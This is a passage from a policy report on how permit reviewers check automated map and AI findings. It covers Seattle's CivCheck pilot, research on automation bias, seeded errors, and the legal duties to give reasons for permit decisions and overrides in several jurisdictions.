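A reviewer corrects a wrong finding only if all four conditions hold. The chance of a correction, *d* in the referral formula, is therefore the product of the four conditions' probabilities, each calculated assuming the earlier conditions hold. If each probability is 0.9, *d* is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. For *d* to reach the 0.8 assumed earlier, each would have to be almost 0.95. If any one condition is very unlikely to hold, *d* is close to zero. In the invented case, even a careful, independent reviewer will see 33 m if they have only the older wetland map.

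No published study appears to have measured d for permit reviewers, or for anyone who checks GIS findings before a permit decision. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) covers a fairly similar subject, a planning tool that redacts personal data and analyses architectural drawings. Four UK councils are piloting the tool, and planning officers must approve every suggestion it makes. But this requirement doesn't show how many wrong suggestions the officers approve. The evidence therefore has to come from tests of permit tools and from experiments in other fields.

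### Seattle's test of CivCheck

Seattle tested CivCheck between March and October 2025 and finished its evaluation in 2026. The pilot covered small residential buildings, and its two parts measured different things.

To test completeness screening, CivCheck's employees set up 34 checks and ran the tool on 29 applications that city staff had recently screened. Staff had logged 90 reasons for rejecting them. Of these, 35 concerned matters the tool wasn't set up to check, and it found 48 of the other 55, or 87%. To test design compliance review, the tool ran up to 67 checks on each of 57 applications still under review, and the City of Seattle compared its results with the reviewers' decisions.

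| | Completeness | Design compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 29 | 57 |
| Checks set up | 34 | 67 |
| Yardstick | 55 in-scope reasons for rejection | Reviewers' decisions on 1,262 checks |
| Headline result | 48 found (87%) | 91.7% agreement |
| Problems missed | 7 | 6.4% of checks, or about 81 |
| Needless flags | 4 | 1.9% of checks, or about 24 |

*Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?*, a public summary by the City of Seattle, calls CivCheck's completeness checks "87% accurate". That figure is the share of known problems that CivCheck found among those it was set up to check (48 of 55), and needless flags don't lower it. If the 35 problems it wasn't set up to check are included, CivCheck found 48 of 90, or 53%.

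The 92% for design compliance is an agreement rate, and how good it is depends on the share of checks that needed a correction, which the city didn't publish. If that share was 10%, about 126 checks had a real problem and the tool missed 81 of them, or 64%. A program that passed everything would then have scored 90%. If the share was 30%, the tool missed about 21% of the real problems.

The tool was judged against the reviewers' own findings, so a problem that both missed counted as agreement. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much the choice of reference standard can matter. They asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect classifier. Judged against the labels in a public repository, the help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. But the classifier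 had been trained on labels from the same repository, so it could share their mistakes. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees graded 23 of the images as indeterminate. Judged against the panel's grades for the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant. The panel members often disagreed with one another, so their grades are also an imperfect standard.

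Seattle had a similar overlap. CivCheck adjusted its checks during the pilot to match the reviewers' interpretations, and agreement improved. Some of that improvement could have come from matching the reviewers' habits, including any that depart from the code.

Coverage limits how much time the tool can save, because an application avoids a review cycle only if the tool catches everything that would have caused one. The city estimated that the pilot's checks would cut the median time to pass intake from 54.5 days to 29, and that automating every intake check would cut it to 8. For plan review, the estimated drop was from 161 days to 146 and 117, respectively. These estimates assume applicants fix every error the tool finds.

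Staff mostly liked the tool. Of 13 permit reviewers who answered a survey, 11 agreed that it helps applicants submit more complete applications, though three said it would not speed up approvals. Several found the interface clunky and said the tool opened irrelevant documents and failed to recognise text in images. In a focus group, staff worried that reviewers might look only at the items on the tool's list. Structural reviewers were more sceptical than others that AI could assess complex engineering.

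The results are weak evidence about map findings. CivCheck read forms and drawings, and the pilot didn't connect it to the city's GIS data, although staff wanted it to. A check of front yard depth resembles the setback check in the invented case because both compare a distance with a limit. The front yard check can therefore show whether software applies a rule correctly, but not whether a wetland layer is right. The pilot also measured the tool's performance, not that of the reviewers, who made their judgments first.

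### From one check to a whole application

Even when each check is 92% accurate, an application that goes through many checks is likely to have at least one wrong result. With 40 independent checks, the chance that all of them are right is 0.92⁴⁰, or about 4%, and an average of 3.2 results would be wrong.

Seattle averaged about 22 checks per file, with 91.7% agreement. At that rate, about 15% of files would have no errors, or more if the errors cluster. Colorado Politics' *Denver considers AI-powered permitting contract* reports that Robert Peek, a Denver permitting official, cited "99% alignment with reviewer expectations" in other cities. Even at that rate, about a third of applications with 40 checks would contain an error. For a 90% chance that all 40 are right, each check would have to be about 99.7% accurate.

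A reviewer should therefore expect to find a mistake in many files. The trouble is that the file doesn't show which result it is.

### Whether the reviewer can see the error

People notice some kinds of error far more easily than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people recruited online ten tables from company reports. Each came with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that the researchers presented as the work of an AI, and the participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had planted the errors themselves:

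| What was wrong with the figure | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A breach of the written rules on which figures count | 31% |

On another table, the figure was right but it took specialist knowledge to see why, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

The same order seems likely in a permit office, although planners know their codes better than these participants knew emissions accounting. A reviewer would probably notice a distance of 330 m where the drawing shows 33 m. A wrongly encoded rule, such as one that measures from the centre of the building, is much harder to notice.

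The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Its two forms are acting on wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it. A false "no conflict" finding can lead to the second, which researchers often leave out of their studies. For example, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, covers only wrong advice that people followed.

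Reviewers may also be more likely to let the machine's worst errors stand. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

The closest real case involving maps is in taxation. France's *Foncier innovant* system uses AI to trace buildings and swimming pools on aerial photographs, then compares them with what owners have declared. An official checks every mismatch before the tax office acts on it. According to a 2025 report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, more than 60% of the detections are false. For example, farm tarpaulins and solar panels can be mistaken for pools or roofs. The tax office chose to accept this rate because a stricter setting would have missed more undeclared property.

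Officials who know that most detections are wrong have good reason to look closely. A permit reviewer, by contrast, sees mostly correct findings. In the earlier example of a valley where 4% of "no conflict" findings are wrong, there are 24 correct ones for every mistake. The French check also covers only what the software detects, so officials never review a pool it misses. A permit office that reviews every "conflict" finding but accepts "no conflict" findings without review will likewise miss any conflict the software missed.

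### Time, evidence and Denver's smaller staff

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research from aviation, medicine and the military in which people skipped independent checks more often under a heavy mental load. The evidence on time pressure alone is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the time participants took was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy before the researchers controlled for age, attitudes and other factors. With those controls, people who took longer missed fewer errors but also changed more correct figures.

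Denver bought CivCheck, the AI tool Seattle tested, under a $4.6 million contract. Denverite's *Denver hopes $4.6M for artificial intelligence will fix delays and complaints* (2026) reports that the council approved the purchase months after the mayor had laid off 19 planning department employees and cut 40 open jobs there. Those 59 jobs were almost 20% of the department's headcount, and the people laid off included at least three plan review specialists. Jon Ewing, a spokesperson for the mayor's office, told Denverite that the technology would not lead to further layoffs.

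Council member Sarah Parady pointed out that the contract money could have gone to staff instead, and asked the department to review the contract after a year. The vendor presents the staff shortage as a reason to buy the tool. Julia Richman, an executive at CivCheck's owner, told Denver7 in *Woman who faced months-long wait with Denver permitting* that the department had "tons and tons of work" and no additional colleagues to do it. In her view, the tool takes over slow, low-value tasks.

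The time savings claimed for intake are small compared with the job cuts. Denver receives close to 1,000 applications a month, and Peek told council members that saving even 5 to 10 minutes on each would be a huge help. That would save 83 to 167 hours a month, or roughly half to one full-time job. If intake took 10 minutes instead of 30, as he said it does in other cities, the saving would be about 333 hours a month, or two jobs. Fewer review cycles could save much more, and Peek expects staff to spend the time they gain on complex work. Not all of the lost jobs involved reviewing permits. Still, there is no evidence in these figures that the remaining reviewers will have more time for each doubtful finding.

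Denver's reviewers also work to a deadline. Since April 2025, the city has aimed to finish its part of every permit within 180 days, and it may refund up to $10,000 in some cases if it fails. Questioning a finding uses some of that time, which a reviewer can save by confirming it instead.

In France, the number of government land surveyors also fell, from 1,156 in 2015 to 816 in 2025. The decline began before the AI system arrived, but the system then gave the surveyors new checking work. A pool is taxable only if it is fixed in place and can't be moved without demolishing it. Photographs alone often can't show this, so officials often have to contact the owner, however long they study the images.

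### Whether reviewers are willing to disagree

A reviewer can blame the software for a wrong finding they confirmed, but not for a wrong override. Research on bail suggests that this difference affects decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. The results fit the explanation that judges suffer less for a mistake when they followed a recommendation. A "no conflict" finding could protect a planner in the same way.

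Public pressure doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that, just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. The judges seem to have chosen the decision that was easier to defend, without becoming more accurate.

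The effort of making a correction can also deter reviewers. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they also changed fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and that accuracy difference disappeared in the fuller statistical model.

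Even with equal accuracy, a permit office could get a worse result, because a false "no conflict" usually does more harm than a false "conflict". If the override form requires a corrected distance, a reviewer who suspects that a reported distance of 33 m is wrong but has no survey may confirm it. An option to reject the finding without entering a new distance avoids this.

Participants who were sceptical of AI did better than those who favoured it, mainly because they missed fewer errors, although they also changed more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, but it was only £0.75.

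Reviewers are not always reluctant to override an algorithm. In the bail studies, judges disagree with algorithms quite often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites one setting in which they followed the recommendation only 70% of the time. This complicates Ben Green's 2022 argument, summarised in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice.

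### Whether overrides improve decisions

Disagreement helps only if the reviewer is right more often than the software in the cases where they disagree. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) tested this for bail judges. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have misbehaved if released, so Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed methods to estimate accuracy without those outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

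The successful judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events, though the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. In permitting, a new survey is a good reason to override a finding of "no conflict", but a flood at a different house last month probably isn't.

Planners also have an advantage over judges deciding bail, who must predict what a person will do and have no evidence that day that can settle it. A surveyor can measure the distance to a wetland before anyone signs the permit.

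Field evidence from child protection is more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues argued for keeping people involved, using child-welfare screening decisions that staff made after seeing erroneous risk scores. A later field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), found that workers and an algorithm together made better and more equitable decisions than either alone. The algorithm reduced the workers' tendency to investigate Black children, especially those it scored as low risk, while the workers prevented some unneeded investigations that the algorithm would have caused. The law there required evidence other than the algorithm's score before the agency could investigate an allegation of maltreatment, so workers had their own evidence to weigh against the score.

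Even a good reviewer can add errors if the software is rarely wrong. Suppose a tool reports 1,000 "no conflict" findings and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 66% of the wrong findings (d = 0.66) fixes 33 and misses 17. If the same reviewer also wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct findings, that adds 19 new errors. The total still falls, from 50 to 36.

If a better tool gets only 10 wrong, the reviewer corrects about 7 but adds about 20 new errors, so the total rises from 10 to about 23. The review may still do more good than harm, because in the earlier example each false "no conflict" costs $20,000 and each false "conflict" only $2,000. On those figures, it prevents about $132,000 in losses and causes about $40,000, before counting the reviewer's time. But an agency that buys a more accurate tool and keeps the same review process can't assume that every override will still improve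 the results.

### Judging before seeing the finding

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to their own answer before the software shows its result. *AI Watchdog* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, reports that designs of this kind reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. But in a study with 373 participants, three versions failed to reduce bias in decisions about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. People also tend to dislike these designs. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, participants in a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues preferred and trusted the designs that protected them less.

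*First Impressions* (2026) offers similar evidence from online shopping. AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they came first. When people had already read the customers' reviews, the summary often didn't change their opinion. Similar resistance would help a permit reviewer reject a false finding, but it could also lead the reviewer to ignore a correct one.

Participants in the US Military Academy comparison also answered before they received advice, and in both samples they switched from their own answer to wrong advice in fewer than 10% of cases. The low rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much answering first contributed.

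A permit tool could first show the reviewer the newest aerial image with the building's outline but no result. The reviewer would mark the nearest wetland edge and choose "inside", "outside" or "can't tell" before seeing the tool's result of 33 m. The "can't tell" option is needed because people who mark aerial images tend to leave out what they aren't sure of. In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024), participants looking for solar panels rated 84% of the objects they marked as high confidence and only 6% as low. A reviewer who leaves out doubtful wetlands would repeat the map's most common mistake.

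Judging a finding before seeing the tool's answer takes most of the time an ordinary review would take, so doing it for every finding would cancel out the time the software saves. It makes more sense for findings the tool refers and for the random sample of findings that passed without referral, where an independent answer is worth the extra minutes.

### Showing the source map

Showing reviewers the map behind a finding doesn't necessarily make them more critical of it. *AI Watchdog* reports that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

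A map can meet that condition if the screen shows the measured line from the wall to the wetland's edge. The reviewer can then see in seconds whether the line starts at the right wall and whether the outline includes the deck. The same screen should give the date of the source image and the margin of error in the edge's position, because a thin line labelled "33 m" otherwise looks more exact than the measurement is.

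A reviewer can't see what a source map leaves out by looking at the map alone, so they also need a recent photograph or a second layer beside it. Comparing the sources takes work. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewing marked-up images can be almost as tedious as marking them, and that people avoid the effort when they can. A tool can reduce that effort by opening both sources at the same place and scale. None of these experiments tested such a display with permit reviewers, so its effect on their overrides is unknown.

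### Seeded errors

An agency can also plant known mistakes among real findings and count how many its reviewers catch, which is the most direct way to measure d. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a related practice, training that includes cases known to be wrong. It also says that overriding a finding should not hurt people's careers in offices that measure them by how much they process. No trial in permitting supports either proposal.

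Seeding errors seems better suited to measuring reviewers' vigilance than to increasing it. Beck and colleagues gave some participants three wrong suggestions at the start and others three right ones, and found no meaningful difference in how many later mistakes the two groups caught. An agency could also tell reviewers which errors they missed, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would help.

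The result depends largely on which errors the office plants. An office that plants only mistyped distances might measure a d of about 0.8 and never learn that its reviewers miss most mistakes in the encoded rules. Old applications where a survey later contradicted the map are a better source, because those errors really occurred. The office should use copies of closed files, so that a planted error can't end up in a live permit or delay an applicant.

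The office also needs to seed a fair number of errors. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, the estimated detection rate d is 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.91. Twenty errors per person would be far too few to rank individual reviewers, though the office could pool the results and compare types of error. If reviewers catch most of the misplaced edges but few of the missing wetlands, they probably need recent photographs more than reminders to be careful.

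## What reasons a reviewer must give

A reviewer who changes "no conflict" to "inside the setback" should expect someone to ask why. The law and agency policy contain several duties to explain, and people often confuse them. The agency may have to give reasons for granting or refusing the permit. It may also have to explain how it uses AI. The reviewer may have to explain a departure from the machine's finding. In the United States, these duties bind different people:

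| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the permit decision | The agency | The applicant and, if someone sues, the court | Statutes and case law, federal or state |
| Explanation of AI use | The agency | Mostly the White House and the public | Federal AI policy, for federal agencies |
| Explanation of an override | The reviewer | The agency | The agency's own procedures, if it has any |

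An agency can meet one duty and fail another. A letter refusing the house because it is 28 m from a wetland gives a reason even if it never mentions software. A web page describing the screening tool in detail doesn't explain to the landowner why the house failed. A careful note about the survey doesn't help the landowner if it stays in a staff file and the letter says only "denied".

### Reasons for the permit decision

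The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, generally requires an agency that denies a written application to give a brief statement of its grounds. A court can also set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the Supreme Court has explained over several decades what an agency must say to keep its decision from being set aside on those grounds.

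The oldest rule is that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the record shows. It comes from the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp*. Managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock during a reorganization, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange it on the same terms as other shareholders. The Commission relied on principles that courts had developed for people in positions of trust. The Court held that those principles didn't support the order. The Commission might have justified the order in some other way, but it hadn't done so.

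The standard is not strict about style. The Supreme Court (1943) added that it was not asking the Commission to justify itself in "any particular manner". The Commission also got a second chance. When the case returned in 1947, Justice Murphy wrote for the Court that the Commission had "recast its rationale" and reached the same result, which the Court upheld four years after rejecting the original reason.

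Suppose a federal agency had refused a permit for the house in the invented case and recorded only "inside the setback, 26 m on the image layer" as its reason. If the landowner showed in court that the layer was unreliable, the agency's lawyers couldn't defend the refusal by citing a survey that gave 28 m but that nobody had relied on. The agency would probably have to decide again.

The Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) deals with the quality of the reasoning. The national traffic safety agency had dropped a requirement that new cars have automatic seatbelts or airbags, partly because it expected people to detach the automatic belts. The Court found that the agency had ignored a critical difference between detachable automatic belts and ordinary manual ones, and had not explained why it didn't require belts that could not be detached. The agency's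 judgment therefore had no rational connection to the facts.

This review is narrow. In an earlier case about trucking licences, the Supreme Court held that judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's, but that the agency must connect the facts it found to the choice it made. A court reviewing a map check would ask whether the agency had explained why it preferred the survey to the image layer, not whether the court would have preferred it too.

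These cases don't mention machine findings or create a separate duty to explain an override. But the 33 m finding is evidence in the file, and the Court in *State Farm* also warned agencies against explanations that run counter to the evidence before them. A refusal that ignores the 33 m finding is therefore at risk, as is an approval that ignores the 26 m figure. Legally, the reviewer must address the evidence against the decision, whether that decision confirms the finding or overrides it.

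### Deference after *Seven County*

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court made environmental reviews harder to challenge. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal agency for saying too little in its review about the effects of more drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of a NEPA review, as long as the agencies' choices are reasonable and reasonably explained.

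An agency that orders one survey instead of three, or prefers field evidence to a newer GIS layer, should usually receive this deference. But a judge has little to defer to if the file contains two contradictory distances and no explanation.

Saren (2025), in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, expects closer scrutiny of AI-generated reviews because the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024. That ruling concerned questions of law, so it could matter to whether a deck counts as "building" under a federal statute, but much less to where a wetland's edge lies. Saren's narrower warning, that AI-assisted documents without a traceable rationale may be especially vulnerable, fits the older cases better. Saren also proposes that judges test an AI system's technical reliability as they test expert witnesses, which would require more of agencies than *State Farm*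 does.

In *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, its advice to businesses, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond says it is still unclear how much courts will defer to a determination that relies heavily on AI, and it expects project opponents to exploit doubts about the tools. It advises businesses to make sure the record explains the *human* decision-making. Applicants have an interest in this too, because a poorly reasoned permit may not survive a neighbour's lawsuit.

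### State and local permits

The invented ordinance is local, so the federal cases don't govern it directly. State law determines what reasons a city or county must give, and the rules differ by state and permit type.

In California, the leading case is *Topanga Association for a Scenic Community v. County of Los Angeles* (1974). Neighbours challenged a variance for a mobile home park, and the state's Supreme Court required findings that "bridge the analytic gap" between the raw evidence and the decision. For the invented house, the raw evidence is a distance of 28 m and the decision is a refusal, so the findings would need to state the 30 m rule and the reason for trusting the survey over the maps.

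The *Topanga* rule generally applies where the law requires a hearing, as it does for variances. It may not cover a routine building permit. A city that wants reviewers to give a reason for every override will probably have to require that in its own procedures.

### What federal AI policy adds

The Interior Department has an order on AI, listed in its *Secretary's Orders* as Order 3444 of 17 September 2025. According to Beveridge & Diamond, the order covers permitting among other subjects, directs staff to retain "oversight and accountability", and requires a "human-in-the-loop". That phrase could describe a specialist who orders a survey or a clerk who only clicks "approve". The firm's summary doesn't mention a duty to write down a reason.

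The department's other documents are somewhat more specific. Its AI strategy (Department of the Interior, 2025) commits it to appropriate human oversight for all uses of AI. *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (McMaster, 2025) commits it to "meaningful" human oversight, intervention and accountability across its operations, and to testing AI systems before deployment. The plan requires an impact assessment, with independent internal reviewers, only for *high-impact* uses.

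That term comes from the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, which sets AI policy for federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test and monitor such systems, train their operators and ensure suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal.

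A permitting tool has to pass three tests to count:

1. **It has to be AI.** M-25-21 excludes systems whose behaviour is defined only by human-written rules. A plain overlay that measures 33 m on an existing map is therefore outside the policy. A machine-classified layer or a language model is inside it.
2. **Its output has to be a principal basis for the decision.** If an agency refused the house because the image layer gave 26 m, the layer would meet this test. Once a survey gives 28 m and the agency relies on that, it probably wouldn't.
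3. **The decision has to affect a listed interest.** The list includes access to housing, human health and safety, and critical infrastructure. It doesn't include the environment.

Under the third test, AI behind an "outside the floodplain" finding might well qualify, because a false finding could endanger people. Oddly, if a false "no conflict" finding leads to the destruction of a wetland, the AI behind it might not qualify unless the damage also affected something on the list.

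M-25-21 also names categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and permitting is not among them. A particular permit could still fall under one of these categories, such as the design of public infrastructure that would be dangerous if it failed. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong for a use in these categories must say so in writing. An agency that does not classify an ordinary permitting tool as high-impact does not have to write such a statement.

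The agencies' own classifications support this. The Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* reports no high-impact uses, so McMaster's requirement for an impact assessment currently applies to none of the department's AI uses. According to National Law Review, the only deployed high-impact use in EPA's 2025 inventory helps choose which hazardous waste generators to inspect. The Permitting Council's *AI* (2025), a short notice from the body that coordinates large federal infrastructure permits, reports no current or planned use of AI covered by the memorandum.

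These labels can change. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to high-impact uses, and FedScoop reported that the deadline led some to change their disclosures. M-25-21 warns that adding human oversight doesn't take a use out of the high-impact category.

Even the stronger rules, where they apply, don't require a reviewer to explain an override. The minimum practices also don't require the agency to tell an applicant how the software reached its finding. A landowner seeking a federal permit who wants that explanation has to rely mainly on the general law on giving reasons for agency decisions.

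### Canada and the European Union

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers more kinds of software than M-25-21. It applies to federal systems that assist or replace an official's judgment in an administrative decision, including rules-based systems. A federal permit check that used a plain overlay could therefore fall under it, although M-25-21 would exclude the same tool. The directive does not cover municipal or provincial permits.

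Departments first complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels. It considers effects including harm to the sustainability of an ecosystem and how easily that harm could be reversed, so the loss of a wetland counts. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. When a department refuses a request, the directive generally requires a meaningful explanation. Above the lowest level, that explanation includes the system's role and the main factors in the decision.

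The questionnaire asks whether staff can override the system and whether there is a process for logging overrides. It treats both as safeguards, and a department with enough safeguards gets a lower impact score. An override button therefore counts toward a lower score even if nobody uses it. The questionnaire also doesn't ask whether the reviewer has to give a reason.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. The article does not require anyone to explain an override.

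Land-use permitting isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list covers subjects such as policing, migration, employment and access to essential public benefits, and its entry on critical infrastructure concerns operating that infrastructure safely. A tool that checks whether a house is too close to a wetland would therefore normally fall outside Article 14, and a plain overlay would probably not count as AI under the Act. For certain decisions involving a listed use, Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

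The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A planning office in the EU therefore has no current duty under Article 14, and most of its map checks still won't be subject to one after the new dates.

### The English duty to give reasons

England is a closer comparison because its duty to give reasons comes from planning law and applies whether or not software is used. A local planning authority that refuses permission must state its full reasons clearly and precisely and identify the relevant policies. It must also give reasons for any conditions it attaches. It has no general statutory duty to explain why it granted permission, although other rules require written reasons for some decisions that officers make on a council's behalf.

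The courts have filled part of that gap. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), councillors approved a large housing scheme in a protected landscape, although their officers advised making it smaller. The Court of Appeal quashed the permission because the council had not given adequate reasons, and the UK Supreme Court dismissed the council's appeal. It found that fairness can require reasons for an approval, particularly where councillors go against their officers' advice, the public strongly objects and the scheme departs from important policies.

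Overriding a machine finding looks similar to the Dover case, because someone with authority has departed from a recommendation. But the Dover officers had written a reasoned report, while "no conflict" is one line from a program. The case also concerned the council's determination, not a step on the way to it. It would be a stretch to argue that English law requires reasons for every overridden finding, but it might require them for a contested approval that rested on an override.

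The House of Lords held in *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004) that adequate reasons can be brief, but they must be intelligible and explain how the decision-maker resolved the main points in dispute. In the invented case, the main point in dispute is which distance to believe.

### An adequate rationale for the invented case

A *rationale* is the reviewer's stated reason for an action on a finding, with the evidence relied on. For the invented override, it needs five parts: the finding, the sources that conflict with it, the evidence preferred and why, the rule, and the result. It can be short:

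> The screening tool measured 33 m from the house to the wetland on the older wetland map and reported "no conflict". The newer image layer gives 26 m, and a site survey gives 28 m. The survey outweighs both maps because the surveyor measured the wetland's edge on the ground, while the maps differ by 7 m and either could be several metres off. The ordinance bars building within 30 m of a wetland. The house is 2 m too close, so the result changes to "inside the setback".

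Removing any part causes a problem. Without the original finding, a reader wouldn't know that the reviewer had changed anything. Without the 26 m and 33 m figures, the survey would look like the only evidence. Without the reason for preferring the survey, the landowner couldn't tell whether the reviewer had weighed the sources or picked the one that gave the desired answer. Without the rule, a reader couldn't tell whether 28 m was a problem.

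A good rationale also makes a wrong decision easier to catch. If the ordinance protected only wetlands on the official map, readers could see from this text that the reviewer had applied the wrong rule. If the survey had measured from the deck, and decks didn't count as part of the building, the landowner would know what to dispute.

The reviewer should give more detail when the margin is smaller. At 28 m, with a standard error of 1 m, the chance that the house really complies is only about 2%, so one sentence about the survey is enough. At 29.5 m the chance is about 31%, and the rationale should state the survey's error and explain why the reviewer didn't ask for a second measurement.

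A reason for a rejection can have the same five parts, with an open question in place of the result. Before the survey, the reviewer could write that the older map shows 33 m and the newer layer 26 m, that the limit lies between them, and that a survey is needed. The reviewer should give a reason for a rejection because the landowner may have to pay $2,000 for the survey.

### Why "professional judgment" is not enough

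A reviewer's reason for changing a finding has to favour one answer over the other. Many reviewers would be tempted to write "changed on the basis of professional judgment", which shows who decided but would serve equally well if the reviewer had reached the opposite result.

Reviewers can still use judgment. A wetland specialist may have to decide where a marsh ends and a damp meadow begins, and two competent specialists may disagree. But the specialist can record the basis for the decision, such as "The soil is saturated and the plants are wetland species up to the second fence post, so the edge is there." Another specialist could check this at the site. Some of what an expert notices is hard to put into words, and a rule that accepted only measurements would push reviewers towards evidence that is easy to cite. But a reviewer can nearly always identify what they looked at.

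The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Where AI Fits, and Where It Doesn't* reports a test that Lauren Schramm, an environmental consultant, proposed for AI output. People should not use the output unless they can explain how it was generated, verify its sources independently, and defend it in a public record. The test applies equally well to human output. "Professional judgment", given as a reason, fails at least the second part because it offers no source to verify. It is also an odd reason for a professional to give, because Schramm based the test on a professional code that makes environmental professionals personally responsible for the validity of analyses done under their direction.

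Fluent text can be just as empty. One of Schramm's examples was a paragraph that said four times, in different words, that wetlands are important, followed by a sentence on mitigation that gave no quantity, resource type or proposed measure. A language model could easily draft an override rationale in the same style, or a plausible argument for whichever result the reviewer had already picked. A reviewer who uses a model to tidy the wording should supply the evidence and the preference first.

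### Whether confirming a finding should need a reason

Most agencies that ask for reasons will ask for them when a reviewer changes something, which makes agreement the easier choice. A compulsory text box that appears only on an override could discourage corrections, as the compulsory figure did in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

If a reviewer wrongly confirms a finding of "no conflict", the error is also likely to go unchallenged, because it suits the landowner and the neighbours may not hear of it until construction starts.

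Federal guidance on AI in hiring offers a further argument. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) explains when the US Office of Personnel Management considers AI a principal basis for a hiring decision. The test is what actually supplies the justification. If an official rejects an applicant and records a rationale that merely restates the AI's, without checking it against the application, the AI has supplied the justification, and the agency should treat the use as high-impact. If the official reviews the underlying documents and cites them, the AI generally hasn't supplied the justification.

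Kupor's memorandum is about hiring and isn't an official ruling on M-25-21, but its reasoning applies well to permitting. A permit reviewer who confirms an AI finding with the words "the tool found no conflict" has signed the finding without justifying it. Kupor asks for particular care with *adverse* recommendations, which makes sense in hiring, where the applicant bears most of the harm. In permitting, a favourable finding can do more damage than an adverse one, so reviewers should take the same care with approvals.

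The main argument against requiring a reason for every finding is the time it would take. Suppose a city handles 1,000 applications a month, roughly Denver's volume, and each has 22 findings, the average in Seattle's pilot. If each reason takes two minutes to write, the reasons would take about 733 hours a month, or more than four full-time jobs. That is over twice the 333 hours a month that Denver might save at intake on its most hopeful estimate. Reviewers would soon paste in the same sentence each time, and the few thoughtful reasons would be hard to find.

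Whether the time is well spent depends on how many more errors reviewers would catch. Suppose that having to write a reason for confirming raises *d*, the reviewer's chance of correcting a wrong finding, by an amount *g*. With *p* and *L* as in the referral formula, the requirement pays for itself when

p × g × L > cost of writing the reason

At $75 an hour, two minutes cost $2.50. With L at $20,000, the table shows the expected benefit per finding for two values of g:

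| Mapped distance | Chance of error (p) | Benefit if g is 0.1 | Benefit if g is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
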